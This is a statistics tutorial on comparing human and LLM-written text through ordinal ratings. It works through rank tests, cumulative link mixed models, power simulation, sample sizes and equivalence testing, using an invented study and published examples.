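The hypothetical team needs an analysis that uses the order of the five answers without assuming equal steps between them, and that accounts for ratings that share a rater or a text. Rank tests meet at most the first requirement. A cumulative link mixed model meets both but is harder to fit and explain.

The right choice depends mainly on who rated what:

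| Design | Analysis that fits |
|---|---|
| Each rater scores one text, and no two raters share a text | Mann-Whitney test |
| Each rater scores one pair of texts, one from each source, and no two raters share a pair | Wilcoxon signed-rank test, sign test or paired t-test |
| Raters score several texts each, or several raters score the same text | Cumulative link mixed model |

Most comparisons of human and model text belong in the last row, because researchers rarely have enough texts to show each one to a single rater.

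### Two separate groups of ratings

For the Mann-Whitney test, the team sorts all 600 ratings from lowest to highest and gives each a rank. Equal ratings share the average of the ranks they occupy. The 24 ratings of 1 occupy ranks 1 to 24, so each gets 12.5, and each of the 114 ratings of 5 gets 543.5. The ranks of the 300 model ratings add up to 97,057.5. The lowest total that 300 ratings could have is 45,150, and subtracting it gives the test statistic:

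U = 97,057.5 − 45,150 = 51,907.5

There are 300 × 300 = 90,000 ways to pair a model rating with a human rating. U is the number of pairs in which the model rating is higher, with each tie counting as half. Dividing U by 90,000 therefore gives the probability that a randomly chosen model rating beats a randomly chosen human one:

51,907.5 / 90,000 ≈ 0.58

The same figure can be calculated from the percentages of pairs. The model rating is higher in about 45% of pairs, the human rating is higher in 29%, and 26% are ties, so the probability is 0.45 + 0.26 / 2 = 0.58. Some papers instead report the rank-biserial correlation, which is the first percentage minus the second, here about 0.15. It is 0 when neither source tends to be rated higher and 1 when the model is rated higher in every pair.

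The null hypothesis is that ratings for both sources have the same distribution, which would make the probability 0.5. The naive Mann-Whitney test gives a z statistic of about 3.4 and a p-value of 0.0007, almost the same as the naive t-test. Two sources with the same median can still differ significantly, although researchers often describe Mann-Whitney as a test of medians. The test uses only the order of the answers, so the result would not change if the team relabelled the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

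### Pairs of ratings

If a rater scores a human-written text and a model-generated text for the same prompt, the two ratings form a pair. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences within these pairs, and its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test subtracts paired ratings and ranks the sizes of the differences, so it assumes equal steps between the points on the scale. Suppose one rater gives the human text a 4 and the model's a 5, and another gives the human text a 3 and the model's a 1. The differences are +1 and −2, so the second gets the higher rank. If the researchers had numbered the top answer 7 instead of 5, the order of the answers would be the same, but the first difference would be +3 and the ranks would swap. The order of the answers isn't enough to determine whether moving from 4 to 5 is a bigger change than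 moving from 3 to 1, which is why the test has to subtract. The sign test avoids the assumption by counting only how often each source gets the higher rating, but it treats a one-point lead the same as a four-point lead.

Ties are another difficulty, because the standard signed-rank test discards pairs with a difference of zero, and a five-point item produces many of them. A variant by Pratt ranks the zeros with the other differences before discarding them. Derrick and White (2017), in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, simulated paired answers on a five-point item and found that Pratt's version kept closer to the intended false positive rate than the standard test. Mann-Whitney and the independent-samples t-test, which ignore the pairing, were unreliable when the paired answers were correlated. The paired t-test kept to the intended false positive rate in all the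 simulations and had more power than Pratt's test when the correlation was weak. Since the signed-rank test, like the paired t-test, assumes equal steps, it has little advantage on such data.

Neither rank test accounts for ratings that share a rater or text. Mann-Whitney treats the 600 ratings as independent, and the signed-rank test treats the pairs as independent. With the design effect of 3.7 estimated for the invented data, the Mann-Whitney z falls from 3.4 to about 1.8, as the t statistic did.

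No rater reads both answers to a prompt, so the team cannot pair ratings by rater. It can instead average the ten ratings of each answer and subtract the human average from the model average for each prompt. The team chooses a paired t-test on the resulting 30 differences as its simpler check. This test accounts for several ratings sharing the same text, but it assumes that the steps between adjacent points on the rating scale are equal.

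### What researchers use

Syiem and Velloso audited CHI papers and showed how often researchers make the equal-steps assumption. The 94 papers came from a random sample of the 558 that matched a search for "questionnaire" or "Likert". Syiem and Velloso counted 527 tests on ordinal data, excluding regressions and comparisons that the papers did not name.

| Kind of test | Uses | Assumes equal steps |
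|---|---|---|
| t-tests, analysis of variance and similar | 165 | Yes |
| Aligned rank transform | 93 | Yes |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 61 | Yes |
| Other tests, such as Mann-Whitney | 208 | No |

The aligned rank transform subtracts averages from the ratings before ranking them, which lets researchers study several factors at once. Of the 527 tests, 319 (61%) assumed equal steps between rating points, and 154 of those were tests that many researchers choose in order to avoid assumptions. Within a single analysis, some papers compared three or more conditions with the Friedman test, which does not assume equal steps, and then pairs of conditions with the signed-rank test, which does.

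The 61% is not an error rate, because a paper that makes many comparisons counts many times and the total does not separate single items from questionnaires that add up several items, for which some methodologists defend averaging. Still, researchers rarely used a method designed for ordinal data in the audited papers, which included eight uses of a cumulative link mixed model and two of the version without random effects.

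### From thresholds to probabilities

A cumulative link model, such as the ordered-probit model, is a regression for ordered categories. Below, "regression" means the statistical model, to avoid confusion with the language model that wrote the texts.

As before, the latent variable is a rater's impression of a text's clarity, and four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, divide it into the five answers. The regression's main equation gives the probability of a rating of k or lower:

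P(rating ≤ k) = F(τₖ − β × source)

Here source is 0 for a human text and 1 for a model text, and β is how far impressions of the model texts lie above those of the human texts. F(z) is the probability that a latent impression falls below z when the source is human. In the most common version F is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which resembles the normal curve but has slightly heavier tails. The probability of one particular answer is the difference between two cumulative probabilities:

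P(rating = k) = P(rating ≤ k) − P(rating ≤ k − 1)

For the human texts β drops out, so we can compute the thresholds from the human ratings alone. In the invented study, 5% of human ratings are 1, 20% are 2 or lower, 50% are 3 or lower and 85% are 4 or lower. The threshold for a cumulative share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives −2.94, −1.39, 0 and 1.735.

A β of 0.51 then reproduces the ratings of the model texts. For example, the probability of a 4 is

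P(4) = F(1.735 − 0.51) − F(0 − 0.51) ≈ 0.773 − 0.375 ≈ 0.40

For the five answers, the regression predicts shares of 3%, 10%, 24%, 40% and 23%, and the observed shares are 3%, 10%, 25%, 39% and 23%. In practice, software estimates the thresholds and β together by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

The regression estimates the distances between thresholds from the data (here 1.56, 1.39 and 1.73), whereas a t-test assumes equal steps. These distances are fairly even, which helps to explain why the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test agree so closely.

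### One odds ratio for every cut-off

When F is logistic, β has a simple meaning in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The next table compares the two sources' odds of a rating at or above each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Human share | Model share | Human odds | Model odds | Odds ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
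| 2 or higher | 95% | 97% | 19.0 | 32.3 | 1.70 | 0.53 |
| 3 or higher | 80% | 87% | 4.00 | 6.69 | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| 4 or higher | 50% | 62% | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 15% | 23% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0.53 |

The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) differ by about 0.5 at every cut-off, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. The regression's β is this common difference, 0.51, which gives an odds ratio of e^0.51 = 1.67.

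The proportional-odds assumption is that the true odds ratio is the same at every cut-off. The invented data fit it unusually well. The assumption fails in the earlier reversal example, where the human texts got more 5s but also more low ratings. The odds of a 4 or higher are about ten times as high for the model texts, but the odds of a 5 are a third lower, so a single odds ratio would describe neither. This pattern could occur if a language model reliably wrote good answers but seldom excellent ones.

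Statisticians disagree about how much it matters if the proportional odds assumption is violated. Syiem and Velloso say that researchers should test the assumption and relax it where necessary. Harrell argues in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal* (2020) that the regression usually still gives a reasonable estimate of the overall effect. He later observed in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact* (2022) that reviewers worry a good deal about proportional odds even when they don't worry about equal variances in a t-test.

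Part of Harrell's case is that the regression is closely related to the Mann-Whitney test. In the simulations of Harrell (2022), in *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model*, the odds ratio and the rank statistic agreed almost perfectly. An approximate formula converts one into the other:

probability of a higher rating ≈ OR^0.66 / (1 + OR^0.66)

For the invented odds ratio of 1.67, this gives 0.58, the same as the direct calculation. Mann-Whitney and the regression both reduce the comparison to one overall tendency, so a researcher who accepts Mann-Whitney for two groups has little reason to reject the regression when proportional odds fails. A team that wants to know which source produces more texts rated excellent needs more than the overall tendency. It should look at the odds ratio for each cut-off, and report the ratios separately if they differ widely or change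 direction.

The result of a significance test for proportional odds, such as the Brant test, depends on the number of ratings, just as a normality test's does. A table like the one above shows how large the violation is.

F can also be normal instead of logistic, in which case β measures the gap in standard deviations of the latent variable. For the invented ratings, this β is about 0.29, close to the Cohen's d of 0.28. The two versions usually fit about equally well, so researchers can choose the one whose units their readers will understand.

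### Allowing for raters, prompts and texts

The regression so far treats all 600 ratings as independent, so it overstates the evidence as much as the naive t-test does. The mixed version adds random effects, which are shifts in the latent impression specific to each rater or text. It assumes that the rater shifts and the text shifts each follow a normal distribution around zero, and it estimates the spread of each.

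The function clmm in a package for the statistical software R can fit such a regression. Its manual is *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (Christensen, 2026). The invented team would write:

```
clmm(ordered(rating) ~ source + (1 | rater) + (1 | prompt) +
       (1 | rater:source) + (1 | prompt:source), data = ratings)
```

The part before the tilde is the outcome, and each term in brackets adds one kind of random effect.

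| Term | What varies |
|---|---|
| (1 \| rater) | Some raters are stricter than others |
| (1 \| prompt) | Some questions are harder to answer clearly, whoever answers |
| (1 \| rater:source) | Some raters like the model's style more than others do |
| (1 \| prompt:source) | Some answers are clearer than others from the same source |

The last term represents individual texts, because each prompt has exactly one text from each source. Many worked examples include only a term for participants, so the term for texts is easy to leave out. A participant term alone can be enough when everyone judges the same few objects and the researchers want to generalise only to other people. Researchers who want to generalise to other answers by the same writers and the same model also need the term for texts.

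*Ordinal Models*, a workshop on these regressions, shows how random effects can change a result. In its example, 1,160 festivalgoers rated their mood on a six-point item, and those who had taken hallucinogens in the previous 24 hours reported moods 0.39 standard deviations better (95% interval 0.21 to 0.56). When the regression also let mood and the effect of hallucinogens vary among the six events surveyed, the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.33, but the interval widened to −0.09 to 0.84. With only six events, it is hard to tell how large the effect would be at another one.

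Ordinal mixed models are seldom too slow to use. In the tutorial *Cumulative Logit Link Mixed-effects Models*, a regression with random effects for both participants and items takes about three seconds to fit.

### Reading and reporting the output

Suppose that the invented team's regression gives these results, which are in line with the differences among raters and texts assumed so far:

| Part of the output | Value |
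|---|---|
| Source (model against human) | 0.69, standard error 0.37 |
| Thresholds | −4.00, −1.88, 0.00, 2.36 |
| Standard deviation among raters | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation among prompts | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of raters' taste for a source | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation among texts | 1.28 |

Dividing 0.69 by its standard error gives a z of about 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.06. This p-value is probably slightly too low, because the software uses the normal distribution with only 30 texts per source. The naive regression would have a standard error of about 0.15 and a z of about 3.4.

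The odds ratio is e to the power of 0.69, or about 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 4.1. The raw percentages gave a smaller ratio, 1.7, by comparing all model ratings with all human ratings. The regression instead compares the sources for one rater and for texts that are equally good by the standards of their source. Once it has separated out differences among raters and texts, less variation remains, so the same gap is larger relative to that variation. Odds ratios from regressions with different random effects are therefore not comparable.

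The standard deviation among texts is 1.28, nearly twice the gap between the average human and average model answers, so two answers from the same source typically differ more in clarity than those averages do.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Syiem and Velloso do this in their guide to reporting, where they interpret an odds ratio of 0.303 as meaning that one group was about 3.3 times less likely to report higher physical demand. The odds were 3.3 times lower, not the probability. In the invented data, the odds of a 4 or 5 are 1.63 times as high for model texts, but the probability is only 1.24 times as high (62% versus 50%).

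Another shortcut can also mislead. To find a group's most likely answer, Syiem and Velloso check which two thresholds its latent mean lies between. They use this method on a study in which 102 people rated the usefulness of training in virtual reality. For one group, the latent mean is −0.491, which lies between the thresholds −1.144 and −0.245, so they conclude that a 4 is most likely. Their regression uses a normal F, so the actual probabilities are

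P(4) = Φ(−0.245 + 0.491) − Φ(−1.144 + 0.491) ≈ 0.34

P(5) = 1 − Φ(−0.245 + 0.491) ≈ 0.40

The regression predicts that a 5 is more likely than a 4, because the top category has no upper limit and can cover a large share of the curve. But 12 of the group's 26 members answered 4 and nine answered 5, so the regression fits this group imperfectly. Researchers can check for such mismatches by comparing the predicted percentages with the observed ones.

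The invented team could report its result like this:

> We analysed the 600 ratings with a cumulative link mixed model (logit link), with random effects for raters, prompts, individual texts, and each rater's response to each source. The odds of a higher clarity rating were 2.0 times as high for LLM texts as for human texts (95% CI 0.97 to 4.1, p = 0.06). Raters gave a 4 or 5 to 62% of the LLM texts they read and 50% of the human texts.

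The percentages are most useful to readers unfamiliar with ordinal regression. The team should also report the thresholds, the standard deviations and the software version, explain how it checked the proportional-odds assumption, and include a plot of the ratings.

Whether an ordinal regression has more statistical power than a standard test depends on the data. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed nine questions about workload from the virtual reality study. The original paper had used analysis of variance and found no significant differences among its four groups, while the ordinal regressions found two, for physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). But the regressions made three comparisons for each question, 27 in total, so one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 even if the groups did not differ. A rank test on the physical demand ratings was not significant either. The better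 reason to use ordinal regression is that it treats the ratings as ordered categories and can include effects for raters and texts.

### When the software cannot fit the regression

Sometimes the software stops without finding the parameter values that make the data most probable, and reports that the model "failed to converge". Researchers should not use the resulting estimates. This usually happens because the regression has more random effects than the data can support.

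*Error message in running CLMM models from Ordinal package* (Ozols and Christensen, 2018) is a mailing-list exchange about ordinal mixed models that failed to converge. Ozols had 2,200 ratings of 24 items by 115 participants. His regression let the effects of two factors and their interaction vary among participants, and estimated the correlations among these varying effects. Oddly, the version with the most predictors converged and the simpler ones did not. Christensen, who wrote the package, saw nothing in the design that required such a complicated structure. He advised starting with one random effect for participants and one for items, then adding separate terms such as (1 | item:engagement) and keeping each only if the data supported it.

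Ozols justified his complicated version by citing research on linear mixed models, which found that leaving out variation in an effect produces too many false positives. Following Christensen's advice can lead to this error if the study is too small to detect variation that exists. In the invented study, each rater scores only five texts from each source, so a test might well miss real differences in taste between raters.

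The team can reconcile the two positions by deciding in advance which terms to drop first. Dropping the term for prompts makes the test slightly more cautious, because the regression then counts differences in prompt difficulty as differences between texts. Dropping the term for texts would bring back the inflated z of about 3.4. The team therefore always keeps the term for texts, and drops the term for raters' taste only if the regression still fails without the term for prompts.

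Other remedies are simpler. If hardly anyone chose a 1, the team can merge the 1s with the 2s, because merging neighbouring categories does not change the meaning of β. A different optimiser, the algorithm that searches for the best values, may also work. Quadrature, a more exact method of calculation, is often suggested, but according to Christensen the package offers it only for regressions with a single random effect, so it is not available here.

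The package's clmm function also cannot estimate separate latent spreads for human and model text or relax proportional odds. An older function, clmm2, can do both but allows only one random effect. A team that needs several random effects and unequal spreads can use the R package brms, which fits the same kind of regression with Bayesian methods. These methods combine the data with prior assumptions about plausible values, which also helps when the data alone cannot determine an estimate. *Ordinal Models* describes brms as slower but more flexible.

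If nothing converges, the team reports this and relies on the paired t-test of the 30 prompt averages that it named in advance.

### A study that used both kinds of analysis

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers by licensed therapists with answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The study used 90 questions that people had posted on a public counselling site, each with one therapist's answer, and each LLM answered 30 of them. Each of the 150 ordinary participants read three questions, one for each LLM, and rated the therapist's and the LLM's answers on five statements, such as "This response is clear", from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Another 23 participants, all licensed therapists, also rated whether each answer was professionally acceptable.

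The researchers used the signed-rank test to test whether the LLMs scored higher. It suits these ratings because they are paired: every participant rated both answers to a question. Ordinary participants rated all three LLMs higher than the therapists on all five statements, with every p-value below 10⁻⁷. The licensed therapists also tended to favour the LLMs, but only three of their 18 comparisons had p-values below 0.001, the stricter threshold the researchers used to correct for multiple testing.

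These tests do not account for several participants rating the same texts. For each LLM, 150 participants rated pairs of answers to 30 questions, or about five participants per question. If differences among questions account for 30% of the variance in the paired differences, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The weakest of the ordinary participants' results has a z of about 5.2. Dividing it by √2.2 gives about 3.5, which is still highly significant, so clustering does not explain the LLMs' lead.

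Length might explain some of the difference. The rank-biserial correlation for length was 0.96, so a random ChatGPT answer had a (1 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.98 probability of being longer than a random therapist answer, counting ties as half.

The researchers then fitted a cumulative link mixed model to the ordinary participants' ratings, with a random effect for each participant. The outcome was the LLM's rating minus the therapist's, from −4 to 4, and the main predictor was which LLM had written the answer. The model therefore tested whether this difference varied between LLMs, not whether LLMs beat therapists. Subtracting the ratings treats the steps between scale points as equal, an assumption that a cumulative link model of the original ratings would have avoided.

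The coefficient for Gemini was −1.16 (p = 0.002), an odds ratio of 0.31, and the paper concludes that participants rated Gemini lower than ChatGPT. But the regression also let the effect of each LLM depend on participants' experience of therapy, so this coefficient applies only to people who had never had any. For those with less than a year, the researchers estimated an extra effect of +1.75:

−1.16 + 1.75 = +0.59

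In that group, Gemini did slightly better than ChatGPT relative to the therapists. The regression also suggests that people with more than ten years of therapy favoured Llama (p = 0.006), but only nine people (6% of the sample) had that much therapy.

Wang and colleagues did not fit the regression to the licensed therapists' ratings because they judged 23 people too few for so many predictors. A much smaller regression would have been more realistic. It would have predicted the rating itself from the text's source alone, with random effects for participants and texts. For the 150 ordinary participants, it would also have tested the LLMs' lead over the therapists without subtracting any ratings.

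## How many texts and raters are enough?

The hypothetical team got a p-value of 0.06. The model's answers may be hardly clearer than the freelancers', or 30 prompts may have been too few to detect a real difference. The team could have estimated the second risk before hiring anyone by calculating statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%.

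### Estimating power by simulation

Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, describe how to estimate power by simulation. Researchers generate many artificial data sets that contain the difference they want to detect, run the planned analysis on each and count how often the result is significant. This works for any study that they can simulate on a computer, including designs too complex for ready-made formulas.

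The first step is to choose the smallest difference that matters. Copying the difference from an earlier paper is risky, because published differences are often inflated and the new study would then be too small. Suppose the website's editor would replace the freelancers only if readers gave a 4 or 5 to at least 60% of the model's answers, compared with 50% of the human ones. On the latent scale of the ordinal regression, this is a difference of about 0.57. (As before, the regression's figure is larger than the difference in raw log-odds, ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.)

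The second step is to estimate how much raters and texts vary. A pilot needs several texts from each source and several ratings of each text, or the team can't separate differences among texts from differences among raters. Kumle and colleagues insist that these data must not come from the planned study itself. Suppose the pilot gives the same thresholds and standard deviations as the regression output in the previous section.

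The team can then simulate its counterbalanced plan:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    draw a strictness shift for each of 60 raters       (SD 0.89)
    draw a difficulty shift for each of 30 prompts      (SD 0.39)
    draw a taste shift for each rater and source        (SD 0.45)
    draw a quality shift for each of 60 texts           (SD 1.28)

    for each rater, for each of the 10 texts on the rater's list:
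        impression = the four shifts that apply
                     + 0.57 if the model wrote the text
                     + random noise (logistic)
        rating = 1 + number of thresholds below the impression

    fit the planned cumulative link mixed model
    count a detection if p < 0.05 and the estimate favours the model

power = detections / 1,000
```

The team should also run the program with 0 in place of 0.57. About 5% of the runs should then give a significant difference in either direction. A much higher figure would mean the analysis produces too many false positives. If the regression fails to converge in some runs, the program should apply the fallback rules the team has set for the real data.

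For a design this simple, a formula shows roughly what the simulation would find. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the standard error for counterbalanced designs, which here becomes

standard error² ≈ 2 × 1.28² / prompts + 2 × 0.45² / raters + 13.5 / ratings

The three terms are the variation among texts, the raters' differing tastes and the noise in single ratings. The 13.5 comes from the naive regression, whose standard error was 0.15 with 600 ratings (600 × 0.15²). With 30 prompts, 60 raters and 600 ratings, the sum is 0.109 + 0.007 + 0.023 ≈ 0.139, and the standard error is 0.37. A true difference of 0.57 would give an average z of about 1.53, and z has to exceed 1.96 for significance:

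power ≈ P(Z > 1.96 − 1.53) ≈ 0.33

So the team's study had about one chance in three of detecting the difference the editor cares about. If it had detected the difference, it would also have exaggerated it, because only estimates above 1.96 × 0.37 ≈ 0.73 are significant and the true value is 0.57.

Power calculated by simulation is an estimate. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), which used simulation to choose the number of listeners, reports a power of 87% (there, the probability of recovering the right ranking of systems) from 300 runs, with a 95% interval from 83% to 91%. More runs narrow this interval, but they don't correct errors in the pilot's estimates. If the standard deviation among texts were 0.9 instead of 1.28, the invented study's power for the same ten-point difference would be about 44%, and if it were 1.6, about 28%. A pilot with a dozen texts could easily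 be that far off, so the team should repeat the simulation for a range of standard deviations.

Calculating power after the study from the observed difference adds nothing to the p-value. A result with p = 0.06 always gives a calculated power of a little under 50%, whatever the study's size.

### How large are published studies?

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers with human ratings from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. In 41 papers, it found 117 comparisons between a new model and the best earlier system on a Likert-type scale. Of these, 69% used 100 texts or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common number of ratings per text was three (57%), but a third of the experiments did not report how many they used.

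To estimate the power of such studies, Card and colleagues fitted mixed models to several large sets of ratings and used the results to simulate experiments with high or low variation. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one step on a five-point scale is 0.25. With high variation, which was typical of their data, a study with three raters and 100 texts had too little power to detect differences smaller than about 0.2, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points) took at least ten ratings for each of 100 texts. The 0.29-point gap in the invented example would be 0.07 on their scale.

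Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argued that the usual analysis, a linear model that assumes equal steps between ratings, reduces power. They fitted ordinal models to six data sets and used these to simulate new ratings, with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. Each simulated rater read 25 texts and never saw two systems' versions of the same item, much like the invented team's raters. The researchers then analysed each simulated data set with an ordinal mixed model and with a linear one. The ordinal model detected differences more often in every setting, especially when differences were small and variation was high. With 50 texts it had about as much power as the linear model with 100.

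The size of that advantage is doubtful. Howcroft and Rieser generated their ratings from the same kind of ordinal model they recommended, so the simulated data met its assumptions exactly. Real ratings may not. They also didn't simulate any experiments with equally good systems, so the results don't show whether the ordinal model also produces more false positives. And with 100 simulated experiments per setting, an estimated power of 50% could be off by ten percentage points either way. If using an ordinal analysis generally helped as much as doubling the number of texts, its test statistic would be about 1.4 times as large as the linear one on the same data, but in the invented study both naive statistics are 3.4.

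These two studies describe practice before ChatGPT, but researchers' methods have not changed much since. Mei and colleagues read papers from 2024 and 2025 and found none that used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The medians were 170 rated samples and three raters, and 15% of the papers gave no sample size.

Researchers often rely on precedent instead. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of long stories assembled from fragments of human text, had three people compare 20 pairs of stories. It justifies the number by citing two earlier studies with 48 and 30 stories, and by the effort of reading 500 words at a time. The human ratings mainly served to check LLM judges, which then scored a larger set, so the small sample matters less than it would in a study that relied only on people. But if readers preferred one method's story in 65% of all possible pairs, a sign test on 20 pairs would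 find a significant difference only about 25% of the time, because it needs at least 15 wins.

### More texts, more raters or more ratings per text?

The formula also shows how much power the invented team would gain by recruiting more raters or writing more prompts. Each cell in this table gives the approximate power to detect the editor's ten-point difference. Every rater still reads ten texts, so 60 raters give 600 ratings however many prompts the team writes.

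| Prompts | 60 raters | 600 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 30 | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| 60 | 50% | 66% | 68% |
| 100 | 63% | 85% | 88% |
| 300 | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 30 prompts, no number of raters can raise the power above about 41%, because additional ratings do not reduce the differences among texts. Better instructions or more careful raters cannot raise it above that limit either, because they only make individual ratings less noisy.

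Judd and colleagues found the same limit on power in psychology experiments, where participants respond to a sample of faces, words or other stimuli. Suppose each rater reads every text, the two sources answer different prompts, and texts account for 30% of the variance. For a medium difference (Cohen's d = 0.5), their formula then puts the maximum power, however many raters take part, at roughly 20% with eight texts in total and 70% with 32. They cite an analysis of one research field in which studies averaged 80 participants and only 12 stimuli. Adding thousands of readers to the six-story study of fiction would hardly have improved its evidence about human and AI stories in general.

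For a total of 600 ratings, the first column of the table shows that collecting one rating per text on 300 prompts gives more than twice the power of collecting ten ratings per text on 30 prompts. This agrees with the simulations by Steen and Markert and by Riley and colleagues, although the latter warn that other kinds of evaluation may have different noise.

Adding texts doesn't always help most, however. Card and colleagues call for more raters per text in particular, and their variance estimates explain why. In their simulations every rater judged every text, so a study with three ratings per text had only three raters. With their high-variation values, the squared standard error for three raters and 100 texts is roughly

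0.11² / 3 + 0.14² / 100 + 2 × 0.26² / 300 ≈ 0.0040 + 0.0002 + 0.0005 = 0.0047

The first term, which comes from raters' preferences for one system or the other, makes up about 86% of the total, and adding texts would not reduce it. In the invented study, by contrast, variation among texts makes up 79%. Judd and colleagues' general rule is that if raters and texts vary about equally, a study gains most from enlarging whichever sample is smaller. If three people supplied all 600 of the invented team's ratings, power would fall from 33% to at most 20%.

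Two studies seem to contradict the advice to prefer more texts. One of them, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), found that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. But it compared how well two models predict human ratings, such as how toxic a comment is. Suppose that people rate a comment 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that model A predicts 3.0 and model B 3.3. Measured against the average rating from 100 people, A's typical error is about 0.22 smaller than B's. Measured against a single person's rating, it is only about 0.04 smaller, because the noise in that rating accounts for most of both errors. More comments would measure this small gap more precisely but would not widen it. Researchers who compare the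 average ratings of two sources don't have this problem, because the noise in single ratings averages out over many texts.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, extended this work by tracking who gave each rating. They compared models on 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. With a budget of 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored that the same people had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when they accounted for it. For comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, accounting for it raised the budget needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. A power simulation that draws a new simulated rater for every rating can therefore greatly overstate a study's power.

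### What the texts cost

The choice between texts and ratings also depends on their prices. Suppose a freelancer charges $20 for an answer, the model's answers cost almost nothing and each rating costs the $0.50 that the team already pays. The next table gives approximate plans with 80% power for the editor's difference, with costs before platform fees.

| Ratings per text | Prompts | Raters | Cost |
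|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 58 | $6,090 |
| 3 | 150 | 90 | $3,450 |
| 7 | 110 | 154 | $2,970 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | $3,000 |
| 20 | 90 | 360 | $3,600 |

Collecting one rating per text requires the fewest ratings but costs the most, because the team has to buy 290 human answers. The cost hardly changes between seven and ten ratings per text, so the team's original choice of ten was sensible. Its mistake was using too few prompts. If human answers cost only $2 each, as they might when a team reuses existing texts, the cheapest plan would have two or three ratings per text.

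The team can reach 100 prompts without giving any rater more to read by adding separate blocks of prompts, each with new raters. Judd and colleagues recommend this approach when each response takes effort. The counterbalanced plan would then have ten blocks of ten prompts instead of three blocks, with 200 raters.

The original study cost $900 at the same prices. With 30 prompts and 60 raters, it had 80% power to detect only a difference as large as 50% versus 68% of answers rated 4 or 5. A team that can't afford more should decide before hiring raters whether a study that can reliably detect only such a large difference is worth the money.

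## What can be claimed from a significant difference, or from none?

In the invented team's study, the model's answers scored 0.29 points higher than the freelancers', with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.08 depending on the analysis. This evidence is too weak to show that the model writes more clearly. It also doesn't show that the two sources are equally clear, although researchers often draw that conclusion from a p-value above 0.05.

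### When a study finds no difference

Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming that there is no difference, so a high p-value cannot prove that assumption. It means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be just as compatible with a large one. After the correction for clustering, the standard error is about 0.165 and the 95% confidence interval for the team's gap runs from −0.03 to 0.61, which includes both zero and half a point.

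For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments on JudgeGPT, a web platform they built. Participants rated each fragment on a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). The average ratings of human and machine fragments did not differ significantly (p = 0.38, d = 0.04), and they conclude that people cannot tell the two apart.

The tiny effect size is better evidence for this than the p-value, but its precision depends on how many times people judged human text. About 98% of the fragments came from models. If the judgements were split the same way, only about 46 concerned human text, and the 95% interval for d would be roughly −0.25 to 0.33. The reported t of 0.87 fits a d of 0.04 only if people judged human text several hundred times, which would narrow the interval to about −0.05 to 0.13. Other counts in the paper are also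 inconsistent. It gives a minimum of five fragments per participant, which would make at least 5,270 judgements from 1,054 people.

### Testing for equivalence

To show that two sources are about equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set a margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and then must reject the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. Lakens (2017) recommends this approach to psychologists, who often take a nonsignificant result to mean that there is no effect.

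The usual method is TOST ("two one-sided tests"). One test checks whether the true difference is below the upper margin, the other checks whether it is above the lower margin, and both have to be significant. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

Suppose the invented team had set a margin of 0.3 points. This is slightly generous, because the difference that the website's editor cares about (60% against 50% of answers rated 4 or 5) comes to about 0.23 points. The 90% interval is

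0.29 ± 1.645 × 0.165 ≈ 0.02 to 0.56

and the two tests give

upper margin: z = (0.30 − 0.29) / 0.165 ≈ 0.06, p ≈ 0.48

lower margin: z = (0.29 + 0.30) / 0.165 ≈ 3.6, p ≈ 0.0002

The equivalence test depends on the larger of its two p-values, so the team cannot claim equivalence. The ordinary test was not significant either. The study shows neither a difference nor equivalence, and the team should say so. The 90% interval excludes zero, but this does not make the difference significant, because an ordinary test at the 0.05 level corresponds to the wider 95% interval.

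The study had little chance of showing equivalence. Its 90% interval is 0.54 points wide and the band from −0.3 to 0.3 is 0.6 points wide, so the study could show equivalence only if the observed gap was within 0.03 points of zero. Even if the sources were exactly equal, this would happen in only about 14% of such studies. With a margin of 0.23, the band would be narrower than the interval, so the study could not have shown equivalence.

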